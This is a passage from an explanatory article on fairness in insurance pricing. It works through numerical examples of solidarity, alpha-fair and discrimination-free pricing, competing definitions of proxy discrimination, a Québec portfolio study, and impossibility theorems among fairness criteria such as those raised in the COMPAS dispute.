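The formula for the payments has to include every fact that insurers could use to select customers. Suppose it takes account of place but not group, so that an insurer receives 160 for each urban customer and pays 160 for each rural one. At a premium of 400, its expected gain or loss on each customer is:

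| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | −40 | −160 |
| Group B | +160 | +40 |

Insurers no longer gain on average by preferring rural customers, but they gain by attracting group B and avoiding group A. To remove that incentive, the regulator would have to include the protected attribute in the formula. Customers would then pay the same regardless of group, but only because the regulator had estimated how much each group costs.

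### How pool size changes the comparison

So far, one customer's subsidy has always been another customer's loss. Donahue and Barocas show that this need not hold once an insurer must protect itself against bad years. If it collected only its expected claims, it would fall short about half the time. They therefore set total premiums at

expected claims + b × standard deviation of claims

With b = 2, claims exceed premiums in about 2.3 percent of years. Chance fluctuations partly cancel out in a larger pool, so the extra margin per person falls.

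The example has 500 low-risk drivers, each with a 2 percent chance of losing a $1,000 car, and 500 high-risk drivers, whose chance is either 2.5 or 4 percent. The table gives the premiums in dollars.

| | Low-risk drivers | High-risk drivers |
|---|---|---|
| High risk is 2.5%, separate pools | 32.52 | 38.96 |
| High risk is 2.5%, one flat price | 31.88 | 31.88 |
| High risk is 4%, separate pools | 32.52 | 57.53 |
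| High risk is 4%, one flat price | 40.77 | 40.77 |

The flat price is cheaper for everyone when the risks are 2 and 2.5 percent, but low-risk drivers do better on their own when the higher risk is 4 percent. Donahue and Barocas prove that under the largest subsidy that keeps low-risk drivers in the pool, those drivers pay exactly what they would pay in a separate pool. High-risk drivers pay the rest, which by this formula is about 49 dollars each in the 4 percent case. That is less than the 57.53 dollars they would pay alone, but more than the flat price. A larger subsidy would have to come from taxes or some other source outside the market.

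By the same formula, the flat price benefits low-risk drivers only if the high risk is below about 2.6 percent. The benefit also shrinks as insurers grow. With a thousand times as many drivers of each type and risks of 2 and 2.5 percent, low-risk drivers would pay 20.40 in their own pool and 22.80 in the shared one. In the example with groups A and B, the flat price would still be worse for rural members of B. With claims of 12,000 and the same margin, they would pay about 309 in their own pool and 496 in the common one. Donahue and Barocas also assume that losses are independent, which describes floods poorly.

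Their results also complicate actuarial fairness. They prove that an insurer cannot collect exactly what it needs while making each type's premium independent of the other type's size and risk. Under one scheme, which divides the margin according to how much each driver adds to the variance, low-risk drivers pay less when the other drivers are riskier. Their premium is 28.36 when the others' risk is 2.5 percent and 27.28 when it is 4 percent. But these effects all come from the margin. Expected losses still do not depend on who else is in the pool, so the basic definition of actuarial fairness still holds.

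### Alpha-fair pricing

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, propose a compromise with a parameter, α, between 0 and 1. Customers who share the same permitted facts x form a class. If d and d′ are two values of the protected attribute and f is the premium, the rule for each class is:

f(x, d) / f(x, d′) ≥ α, whichever premium is lower

When α is 0.8, nobody may pay less than 80 percent of what another member of the same class pays. The premiums from each class must also cover its expected claims. Among the price lists that meet both conditions, the model selects the one with the smallest average squared difference between premiums and losses.

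Applied to the example, with place as the permitted fact, the model gives these prices:

| α | A, urban | B, urban | A, rural | B, rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 600 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 586 | 469 | 292 | 234 |
| 1 | 560 | 560 | 240 | 240 |

The parameter has no effect until it exceeds a ratio already present between the best-estimate prices. Even when the parameter is 1, urban customers pay more than twice as much as rural ones. Zhang and colleagues call the prices at this end of the scale "solidarity fair", but urban and rural customers do not share costs with each other at all. To reach the flat price, a regulator would also have to treat location as a restricted attribute.

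The requirement to cover claims sets a minimum on what an insurer collects but no maximum, so everyone can end up paying more than they would if they shared costs fully. Suppose 90 percent of a class have an expected loss of 100 and the rest have one of 1,000. Full sharing would mean a single price of 190, but at α = 0.8 the model charges low-risk customers about 204 and high-risk customers about 254. Zhang and colleagues observe part of this in their simulations, where low-risk customers sometimes pay more than the single price. Requiring the insurer to collect exactly the expected claims of each class would fix the example by lowering the prices to about 185 and 232.

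Zhang and colleagues tested the model on simulated claims and on American health insurance data, with sex as the protected attribute. In one set of simulated data, the average squared error rose from 1,659 at α = 0.01 to 1,697 at 0.4 and 12,798 at 0.99. In the health data, the error stayed at 10.41 up to 0.6, then rose to 10.70 at 0.8 and 17.03 at 0.99. The researchers suggest plotting the error before choosing α, and consider a high value easier to defend where the error barely rises.

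This is a reasonable way to measure how much solidarity reduces accuracy, but a strange way to decide how much people owe each other. The error stays low when the model hardly has to move premiums away from expected losses, so a regulator who followed the curve would choose the most solidarity where people's risks differed least.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check whether premiums are equal by reading a price list, and can test a chosen α by dividing one premium by another. An insurer may fail this ratio test even if it tries to comply. In the health data, the trained model failed that test in 2.93 percent of cases at α = 0.99.

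*Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that risk solidarity implies a clear way to measure the fairness of premiums, while chance solidarity leads to sufficiency, a test that compares the average losses of different groups among people who pay the same premium. The auditor therefore needs to know which kind of solidarity applies before choosing a test, and claims data cannot settle that question. The flat price in the example fails sufficiency because urban members of A cost more than urban members of B, and a supporter of risk solidarity would expect that failure.

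Someone must also decide who belongs to the pool. De Wit and Van Eeghen mention insurers that accept only farmers or only civil servants. Each could charge all its members the same premium and pass a test of equal premiums, even if the two groups paid very different prices. The urban and rural insurers that charge 560 and 240 would also pass. A regulator who compared prices across the whole market would notice the difference, but would still have to decide whether urban and rural customers should share their costs.

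## Proxy discrimination and its rival definitions

Suppose a law forbids the insurer in the example from pricing by group, and the insurer complies by deleting group from its data. It now charges urban customers 560 and rural customers 240, the average loss in each place. Living in a city adds 320 to the premium, but within each group it adds only 200 to the expected loss. The other 120 arises because most urban customers belong to group A, whose members cost more wherever they live. Premiums therefore still depend partly on group, with address serving as a proxy for it.

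Many actuaries and lawyers would call this proxy discrimination. Some reserve the term for deliberate evasion of the law, while others would apply it to any price list on which one group pays more. A regulator who bans proxy discrimination has to choose a definition before insurers can know which price lists are legal.

### Four definitions

Under the narrowest definition, an insurer discriminates by proxy only if it intentionally uses a neutral factor in place of a forbidden one. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, report that people historically understood the term this way. Their standard case, which almost everyone condemns, is the redlining of Black neighbourhoods as a covert way of refusing Black customers. Under this definition, the insurer that deleted the group column would be innocent, because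 it uses place only to predict claims. An insurer whose software had found a proxy that none of its staff knew about would also be innocent.

Prince and Schwarcz replace the requirement of intent with two conditions. A neutral practice must disproportionately harm a protected group, and it must be useful to the firm "at least in part" because it does. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a motor insurer that predicts claims from whether people shop at a men's clothing store. Shopping there predicts claims because it indicates who is a man, not because it causes crashes.

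An analyst can test for proxy discrimination by adding the protected attribute to the model and checking whether the neutral factor still predicts anything. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for cancer risk. Membership would probably stop predicting claims once the model included people's genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genes. But it would probably still predict claims if the model included race instead, so it is not a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay most of the extra premiums.

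The words "at least in part" determine whether place counts as a proxy. In the example, place still predicts losses once the insurer takes account of group, but the difference it accounts for falls from 320 to 200. If a proxy has to lose all its predictive power, place is not a proxy. If losing some is enough, place is a proxy, and so is nearly every rating factor correlated with group. A regulator could ban the clothing-store factor without losing anything of value, but banning place would remove the 200 that does not come from group as well as the 120 that does.

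A much broader definition counts any unequal outcome between groups as proxy discrimination, whatever the reason for it. The insurer's new prices meet this definition because members of A pay 496 on average and members of B pay 304. Anyone with the premiums and the group labels can check for such a difference. Disparate impact in law is narrower, because a firm can usually defend an unequal effect by justifying the practice that causes it.

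The fourth definition is causal. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, a study for the Casualty Actuarial Society, hold that each factor's influence on the price should match its causal effect on claims, with no indirect link through the protected attribute. They prefer the term "proxy effects" to "proxies" because a valid risk factor can also carry information about someone's group. Applying this definition requires asking what would happen if a factor changed, such as whether a household would have fewer accidents if it moved to the country.

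### Postcodes, credit scores and telematics

Redlining by postcode meets all four definitions if the address has no effect of its own on losses. A modern insurer that uses postcodes because they predict claims lacks the intent to discriminate. Whether it discriminates in Prince and Schwarcz's sense depends on how much of the postcode's predictive power remains within each group. Prices will differ between groups if the groups live in different places and the insurer's prices vary by place. The causal question is harder because postcodes can predict claims both through conditions in the area, such as bad roads and car theft, and through habits that residents would keep if they moved, such as driving long distances.

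Credit scores are a better candidate for a proxy, but the answer depends on the trait they are said to stand in for. Côté and colleagues give an illustrative diagram in which credit history has no effect on claims but is correlated with them because income affects both. Under those assumptions, a strictly causal definition would exclude the score from pricing. Under Prince and Schwarcz's test, the score would be a proxy for income, but not necessarily for race. If low scores predicted claims equally well among Black and white drivers, the score would not be a proxy for race, even though Black drivers paid more on average. The evidence on income is mixed too. Prince and Schwarcz cite a 2017 article, co-written by Schwarcz, that found no disparate impact by income in one insurer's use of credit-based scores.

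Telematics uses a phone or a device in the car to record how, when and where people drive. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, suggest that such data could make a driver's sex unnecessary for predicting crashes. If men crash more only because they drive differently, and the insurer can measure how they drive, then knowing that a driver is a man adds nothing to the prediction. Telematics would then satisfy Prince and Schwarcz's test and, since driving causes crashes, the causal definition too, although men would still pay more on average.

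Lindholm and colleagues warn that this does not settle the matter. An insurer may charge more for driving at night, and some people drive at night because discrimination in jobs or housing left them with night shifts and long journeys. The researchers call such facts "a constituent part of racialized experience". In that case, no statistical test can separate night driving from group membership, because having to live that way is part of belonging to the group.

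### Three price formulas

In an earlier paper, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, propose to keep useful factors such as place and remove only the part of their influence that comes from guessing the protected attribute. They compare three prices. With Y for the loss, X for the permitted facts and S for the protected attribute, the best-estimate price uses everything:

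μ(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s]

The unaware price leaves out the protected attribute:

μ(x) = E[Y | X = x] = Σ μ(x, s) × P(S = s | X = x)

The sum runs over the groups. Its last factor is the probability that someone with facts x belongs to group s, so the insurer makes use of that probability even if it has never tried to work it out. In the example, 80 percent of urban customers and 20 percent of rural customers belong to A:

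- urban: 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 560
- rural: 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 200 = 240

The discrimination-free price replaces those probabilities with weights P* that are the same for everyone:

μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, s) × P*(S = s)

The natural weights are each group's share of all customers, here one half:

- urban: 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 400 = 500
- rural: 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 200 = 300

City customers now pay 200 more than country customers, which is exactly the difference within each group.

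The correction can be large. In Lindholm and colleagues' invented health insurance records, 157 smokers made 36 claims and 432 non-smokers made 76, so smokers appear to claim 30 percent more often. But 85 percent of the smokers are women, compared with 30 percent of the non-smokers, and women in these records claim more often than men. If the same proportions of women and men are used for both groups, the predicted rates are 0.200 claims per smoker and 0.184 per non-smoker. The difference falls to 9 percent, which means most of the apparent effect of smoking was due to sex.

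Here are the four main price lists for the example with groups A and B.

| | Best-estimate | Unaware | Discrimination-free | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, urban | 600 | 560 | 500 | 400 |
| A, rural | 400 | 240 | 300 | 400 |
| B, urban | 400 | 560 | 500 | 400 |
| B, rural | 200 | 240 | 300 | 400 |
| Average paid by A | 560 | 496 | 460 | 400 |
| Average paid by B | 240 | 304 | 340 | 400 |
| Gap between A and B | 320 | 192 | 120 | 0 |

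On the discrimination-free list, A still pays 120 more than B on average, because more of its members live in cities. Someone who objects to any unequal outcome will therefore object to this list too, but someone who objects only to the use of address as a clue to group will not.

The change from unaware to discrimination-free prices helps the 200 urban members of B, who had been paying 560 for an expected loss of 400. But the premium rises from 240 to 300 for the 800 rural members of B, who have the lowest expected loss of any group. They had been benefiting from the insurer's correct guess that a rural customer probably belongs to B.

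*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes another adjustment, which changes the probabilities in the average to remove the premium's sensitivity to the protected attribute. In its numerical example, the premium rises towards men's best-estimate price as customers become riskier and eventually exceeds it, which an average of the men's and women's prices with fixed weights could not do.

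### Calibration, accuracy and total premiums

The discrimination-free list is not calibrated, because urban customers pay 500 and cost 560 on average, while rural customers pay 300 and cost 240. It also fails the sufficiency test, since among people who pay 500, members of A cost 600 and members of B cost 400. An auditor who used either test to enforce actuarial fairness would reject the list because the insurer had removed the proxy effect.

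These prices also predict losses less accurately than the unaware prices do. Every customer in the example now pays 100 more or 100 less than their expected loss, whereas on the unaware list 80 percent paid within 40 of it. Lindholm and colleagues compared the accuracy of pricing methods on simulated health insurance claims, in which women aged 20 to 40 have extra costs related to pregnancy. The average squared error was 100 for best-estimate prices, 197 for unaware prices and 218 for discrimination-free prices.

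The insurer may also collect the wrong total. In the example, the discrimination-free prices still bring in 800,000 only because belonging to A adds the same 200 in the city and in the country. If urban members of A cost 800 instead of 600, the formula would give prices of 600 and 300, and the insurer would collect 900,000 against expected claims of 960,000. In the simulated health portfolio, discrimination-free premiums averaged 39.63 and expected claims 41.25, a shortfall of nearly 4 percent. There were more women than men at the ages when women cost most, but the formula gave both sexes equal weight at every age. An insurer can make up a shortfall by adding to every premium, and Lindholm and colleagues propose ways to do this.

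### Two formal definitions that disagree

The formula produces prices, but a regulator also needs a way to judge prices that an insurer has produced by some other method. Lindholm and colleagues define the avoidance of proxy discrimination by comparing pairs of portfolios, meaning sets of customers that an insurer might have. Both portfolios in a pair have the same share of each group, the same share of each kind of permitted fact, and the same distribution of losses for each kind of customer. They differ only in how the permitted facts are distributed across the groups. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it gives the same prices in both portfolios of every such pair.

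Swapping where the two groups live gives a second market that meets these conditions. Suppose 200 members of A live in the city and 800 in the country, while 800 members of B live in the city and 200 in the country, with all four expected losses unchanged. Unaware prices change from 560 to 440 in the city and from 240 to 360 in the country. Only the association between address and group has changed, so unaware pricing fails the definition. In both markets, discrimination-free prices are 500 in the city and 300 in the country.

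The mirror market also shows that removing proxy discrimination can make outcomes less equal. Members of A now cost 440 on average and members of B cost 360. Under unaware prices, B pays 48 more than A on average. Discrimination-free prices widen that gap to 120, leaving the lower-cost group worse off on average. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that proxy discrimination can mask disparities between groups as well as increase them.

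The definition is hard to enforce, since an auditor would have to know what an insurer would charge a set of customers that it doesn't have. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, offer another that needs only the actual prices and the best-estimate prices. A price list π avoids proxy discrimination if every price on it has the form

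π(x) = c + Σ v(s) × μ(x, s)

where the constant c and the weights v(s) are the same for all customers, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to at most 1. In the example, this means that city customers may pay up to 200 more than country customers. Prices of 500 and 300 pass, and so do 450 and 350. The flat price passes as well, because an insurer that treats everyone alike is not using a proxy for anything.

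A list that fails receives a score between 0 and 1, which is its squared distance from the nearest acceptable list divided by the variance of its prices. For the unaware list in the original example, the nearest acceptable list is 500 and 300, so the score is 3,600 / 25,600, or about 0.14.

In the mirror market, the two definitions give opposite answers. Unaware prices there are 440 and 360, a difference of only 80, so they satisfy the weighted-average definition and score 0. Under the portfolio definition, they still result from proxy discrimination, because the insurer set them using address as evidence of group. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their two definitions differ. They chose the later one so that an auditor could measure proxy discrimination from observable prices.

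Both definitions cause problems for ordinary commercial practice. An insurer that adds to its prices to make up a shortfall in total premiums no longer strictly satisfies the portfolio definition, because the size of the addition depends on how groups and permitted facts are related. An insurer that adds 20 percent to every discrimination-free price to cover expenses and profit would charge 600 and 360, and the difference of 240 means that the price list fails the weighted-average definition. Lindholm and colleagues consider that result excessive and suggest judging the prediction of losses separately from the commercial adjustment. An auditor must also estimate the best-estimate prices, and the results depend on the type of model the auditor chooses.

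### A price that fails three group criteria

Researchers in machine learning more often judge a model by comparing groups. Independence requires the distribution of prices to be the same in each group. Separation requires the distribution of prices to be the same across groups among people with the same losses. Sufficiency, in its strict form, requires the distribution of losses to be the same across groups among people who pay the same price. Lindholm and colleagues prove that a price can be free of proxy discrimination and still fail all three criteria.

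In their example, women are 35 on average and men are 45, with a standard deviation of 10 years for each. A person's expected loss equals their age, whatever their sex, but men's losses vary slightly more. The insurer charges each person a price equal to their age. A man and a woman of 40 both pay 40 and both cost 40 on average, so sex adds nothing to the estimate, and the best-estimate, unaware and discrimination-free prices are all the same.

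Independence fails by a wide margin, because men pay 45 on average and women pay 35. Separation fails only slightly. Among people whose losses came to exactly 40, men had paid 40.10 on average and women 39.95. Strict sufficiency also fails slightly, and only because men's losses are more spread out than those of women who pay the same price. The price passes Baumann and Loi's version of sufficiency, which compares average losses. The example proves the theorem, but in practice an insurer charging these prices would have trouble only with a regulator who insisted on independence.

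Such a regulator would also have to accept that the result depends on who buys from each company. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes two insurers that charge identical prices based on the same permitted fact. That fact is correlated with the protected attribute at only one of the companies, so only that company fails the independence test.

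Passing the group tests does not show that an insurer has avoided discrimination either. Lindholm and colleagues construct one set of prices that satisfies independence but relies on proxies, and another that satisfies all three criteria even though the insurer openly uses the protected attribute.

### Why avoiding proxies requires protected data

An insurer that knows only where customers live and what they claim will see that urban customers cost 560 on average and rural customers 240. Those averages fit both the example, where the discrimination-free prices are 500 and 300, and a market in which group makes no difference, where they would be 560 and 240. To tell which market it is in, the insurer must know which customers belong to which group.

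The insurer needs data on group membership to calculate the prices of 500 and 300, but it can then quote either price to a new customer without asking about group. One way to calculate these prices is to reweight past customers. The 800 urban members of A each count as 0.625 of a person and the 200 urban members of B each count as 2.5, so that each group counts as 500 people. The weighted average loss in the city is then 500.

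Prince and Schwarcz argue that removing obvious proxies doesn't prevent proxy discrimination, because software will find less obvious ones as long as the protected attribute predicts something that the permitted data doesn't capture more directly. One possible remedy they list is requiring firms to collect data on protected attributes. But customers may reasonably object to telling an insurer their race so that the insurer can avoid using it, and some laws restrict the collection of such data.

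Researchers have therefore looked for methods that work without full access to the sensitive attribute. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) offers a method for insurers that know the attribute for only some customers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with data in which the attribute has been altered to protect privacy. Insurers can also guess race from names and addresses, though Côté and colleagues say that such predictions do not replace direct access.

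### The dispute over causal assumptions

Lindholm and colleagues used tools from causal inference to justify their formula in 2022, but in *What is fair?* they make no causal assumptions, for three reasons. First, guessing a protected attribute from other facts requires only a correlation. Second, many of the correlations in an insurer's data come from the mix of people who bought its policies rather than from any causal process. Third, insurers often don't understand the causal relationships that do exist well.

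Côté and colleagues, by contrast, use the same formula as their benchmark for causal pricing. Both sides agree that, under certain assumptions about what causes what, the discrimination-free price reflects the causal effect of the permitted facts on losses. One assumption is that no unmeasured fact influences both the permitted facts and the losses. Lindholm and colleagues think insurers can rarely verify this, since a driver's health or state of mind may affect claims and no insurer can observe them fully.

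An insurer can show without causal assumptions that, at prices of 500 and 300, an address no longer serves as evidence of group, but it needs them to claim that living in a city causes the remaining difference of 200. Suppose that, within each group, people who drive a lot tend to live in cities and would drive just as much in the country. Living in a city would then have no causal effect on losses. The strict causal definition would rule out the whole city surcharge, while the discrimination-free formula would keep 200 of it.

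Causal assumptions would not settle every case. If past discrimination confined members of A to the cities, and city roads cause accidents, then membership in A affects losses through where people live. The discrimination-free price includes that effect. A regulator could decide that A's members should not pay for it, but a causal diagram would only show where that decision has to be made.

### The 2026 toolbox and a test in Québec

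Most of these arguments rest on invented numbers, but Côté and colleagues later measured proxy effects in a real portfolio of about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017. They used 16 permitted facts and treated the driver's credit score as the protected attribute because it is correlated with race, sex and income. About 40 percent of the sample had poor credit, and claims for at-fault damage averaged about 190 Canadian dollars a year. Actuaries Digital's *Anti-discrimination insurance pricing* (2022) reports that Fei Huang presented work with Xi Xin at a 2022 meeting of actuaries, covering regulations, fairness criteria and pricing models together.

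Three of the toolbox's five benchmark premiums are the best-estimate, unaware and discrimination-free prices, though Côté and colleagues call the last "aware". The "corrective" premium adjusts best-estimate prices until drivers with good and poor credit face the same distribution of premiums, which requires different pricing rules for the two groups. The "hyperaware" premium comes as close to that as possible without using the credit score to set anyone's price.

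The table shows how far apart drivers with good and poor credit are on three measures: the ratio of claims to premiums, the difference between each driver's premium and the aware premium, and the premium itself. Zero means that both groups have the same distribution of that measure.

| Premium | Claims ratio | Difference from aware premium (dollars) | Premium (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 0.04 | 67 | 117 |
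| Unaware | 0.28 | 13 | 63 |
| Aware | 0.34 | 0 | 50 |
| Hyperaware | 0.39 | 10 | 50 |
| Corrective | 0.60 | 50 | 1 |

The zero for the aware premium is true by definition, so the last column is more informative. Deleting the credit score reduced the gap between the groups' premiums from $117 to $63, and also removing the proxy effects reduced it only to $50. Most of the remaining gap came from permitted facts, such as inexperience, that are more common among drivers with poor credit and predict claims in their own right.

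Côté and colleagues call the unaware premium minus the aware premium a customer's "proxy vulnerability". In the example with groups A and B, it is +60 for urban customers and −60 for rural ones. In Québec the average was close to zero, but while most drivers gained a little from proxy effects, a minority were overcharged by 15 to 30 percent. The worst affected were drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance, who made up about 1.6 percent of the portfolio.

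"Overpricing" here means charging drivers more than the aware premium. These drivers' unaware premium averaged 536 dollars and their aware premium 468, but their actual claims averaged 540, so on average they did not pay more than they cost. An insurer that removed the proxy effect would lose about 72 dollars a year on each of them and have to recover it from other customers. About 18 percent of these drivers had good credit. They too would have paid about 63 dollars more under unaware pricing, because they resembled people with poor credit.

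## Proofs that fairness criteria conflict

Proofs published since 2016 show that some natural combinations of fairness criteria cannot be met together when groups differ in their average outcome and nobody can predict outcomes perfectly. These results may limit a regulator who wants to require insurers to meet several definitions of fairness instead of choosing between them. Most of the proofs concern yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a defendant reoffends, so their implications for insurance prices are not obvious.

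### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Let R be a score, S the group a person belongs to, and Y an outcome that is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The three group criteria already applied to prices take the following form for scores, and each must hold for every score r:

- Independence: P(R = r | S = A) = P(R = r | S = B)
- Separation: P(R = r | Y = y, S = A) = P(R = r | Y = y, S = B), for y = 0 and y = 1
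- Sufficiency: P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = B)

An auditor can check independence from the scores alone, but has to wait for the outcomes to check the other two.

If a tool only flags people as high risk or not, separation requires its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) to be equal across groups. The FPR is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags, and the FNR is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. Sufficiency requires, among other things, an equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome.

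### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports ProPublica's finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to be labelled low-risk.

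Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with that label went on to reoffend. Both sides described the data correctly. ProPublica had shown that COMPAS failed separation, and Northpointe had defended it with a form of sufficiency.

Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold for "high risk" too low by counting every score above 4. Chouldechova reanalyzed the data, which covered 6,150 Black and white defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The error rates still differed substantially with a threshold of 7, so the choice of threshold did not explain the disagreement.

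Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) describe a similar, earlier dispute in *The Pokémon Theorem*. In the 1960s and 1970s, specialists in educational and employment testing proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all hold at once. The testing profession later adopted calibration, in the sense of sufficiency, as one of its standards, without any proof that the other definitions were wrong.

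### Chouldechova's identity

Counting people is enough to show why the two sides could not both be satisfied. Take a group of N people with base rate p, the share who will reoffend. The tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. It wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR of the others. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

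Dividing by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 who will not, so the false positive rate is 0.40. In the second group, 300 people will reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 who will not, so the false positive rate is 0.17. People who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

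The developer can equalise any two of the three rates, but the third will then differ. The table shows what can happen in the first group if the second stays the same.

| Rates kept equal | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group, for comparison | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| First group: PPV and FNR equal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| First group: FPR and FNR equal | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| First group: FPR and PPV equal | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

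In the last row, the tool protects innocent members of the first group by missing three quarters of its reoffenders.

In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high among Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which raised the ratio further. Northpointe could not have removed the difference in false positive rates that ProPublica found without making the label less reliable for one group or changing how many reoffenders COMPAS missed.

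### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity applies to a tool that sorts people into two categories. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They consider three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: in each group, a fraction r of the people with score r have the outcome.
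2. Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the score predicts every outcome perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

A short proof uses only averages. Let m₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and m₀ the average score of people without it, which by the balance conditions are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Therefore

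p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

The right-hand side is a straight line in p. If the base rates differ, this line equals p at two points, so it must equal p everywhere. That requires m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, so everyone with the outcome had a score of 1 and everyone else had a score of 0.

When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate, but it then does not distinguish between them. A more informative score may still fail at least one of the conditions.

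Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores. It applies equally to a judge who estimates each defendant's risk without a computer.

Independence conflicts with the other criteria too. The share of a group that a tool selects is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, which makes the tool no better than random selection. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, imagine a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Ten percent of its younger applicants would repay on time, and so would a third of its more experienced ones. In one of their examples, the bank selects 30 percent of those who would repay and 30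 percent of those who would not, in both groups. This satisfies independence and separation, but it does no better than random selection. If the bank selected 80 percent of those who would repay and 20 percent of the rest in both groups, it would satisfy separation but not independence, because it would pick 26 percent of younger applicants and 40 percent of experienced ones.

### From risk scores to prices

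Insurance prices and losses are amounts of money, so a theorem about yes-or-no outcomes may not apply to them. Independence and sufficiency still conflict, however. If both groups face the same distribution of prices (independence), and people who pay the same price have the same average loss whatever their group (sufficiency), then the groups must have the same average loss overall. In the example with groups A and B, the average losses are 560 and 240, so no price list can satisfy both criteria.

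The conflict between separation and sufficiency is more complicated. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how far a score departs from each criterion. Their measure of miscalibration compares the two groups' average outcomes among people with the same score. Their measure of imbalance compares the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Each gives more weight to scores or outcomes that many people share and where both groups are well represented. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they prove that

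miscalibration + imbalance = MSE × [P(S = A | Y = 1) − P(S = A | Y = 0)]

MSE is the mean squared error of the score. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. If both terms on the left are zero, then either the score is perfect or group A is equally common among people with and without the outcome, which means the base rates are equal. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows directly.

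If every claim costs 12,000, the identity applies to the example with groups A and B, because each customer either claims or does not, and a price divided by 12,000 is an estimated probability of a claim. The table gives the two measures for three of the price lists, scaled so that the total for the flat price is 100.

| Price list | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100 | 0 | 100 |
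| Unaware | 40 | 59.4 | 99.4 |
| Best-estimate | 0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

The discrimination-free list is missing because it is not calibrated, so the identity does not cover it.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together, since a more accurate score reduces the total. In their experiments on the COMPAS data, adding useful facts to a model reduced the total, while methods designed to reduce one kind of unfairness tended to increase both another kind and the total. In the insurance example, though, better information reduces the total by less than 1 percent, because nearly all of the error comes from chance, which no rating factor can remove. An insurer can therefore do little except move unfairness, as this identity measures it, from one column to the other.

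There is less reason to require separation in insurance than in criminal justice, because the imbalance it forbids matters less. At the best-estimate prices, members of A who make no claim pay 559 on average, while members of B who make no claim pay 239. A defendant with a high-risk score who never reoffends has some reason to feel misjudged. A driver who makes no claim has much less reason to, since most drivers in any risk class make no claim in a given year and, as Baumann and Loi argue, the premium pays for the risk, not the outcome.

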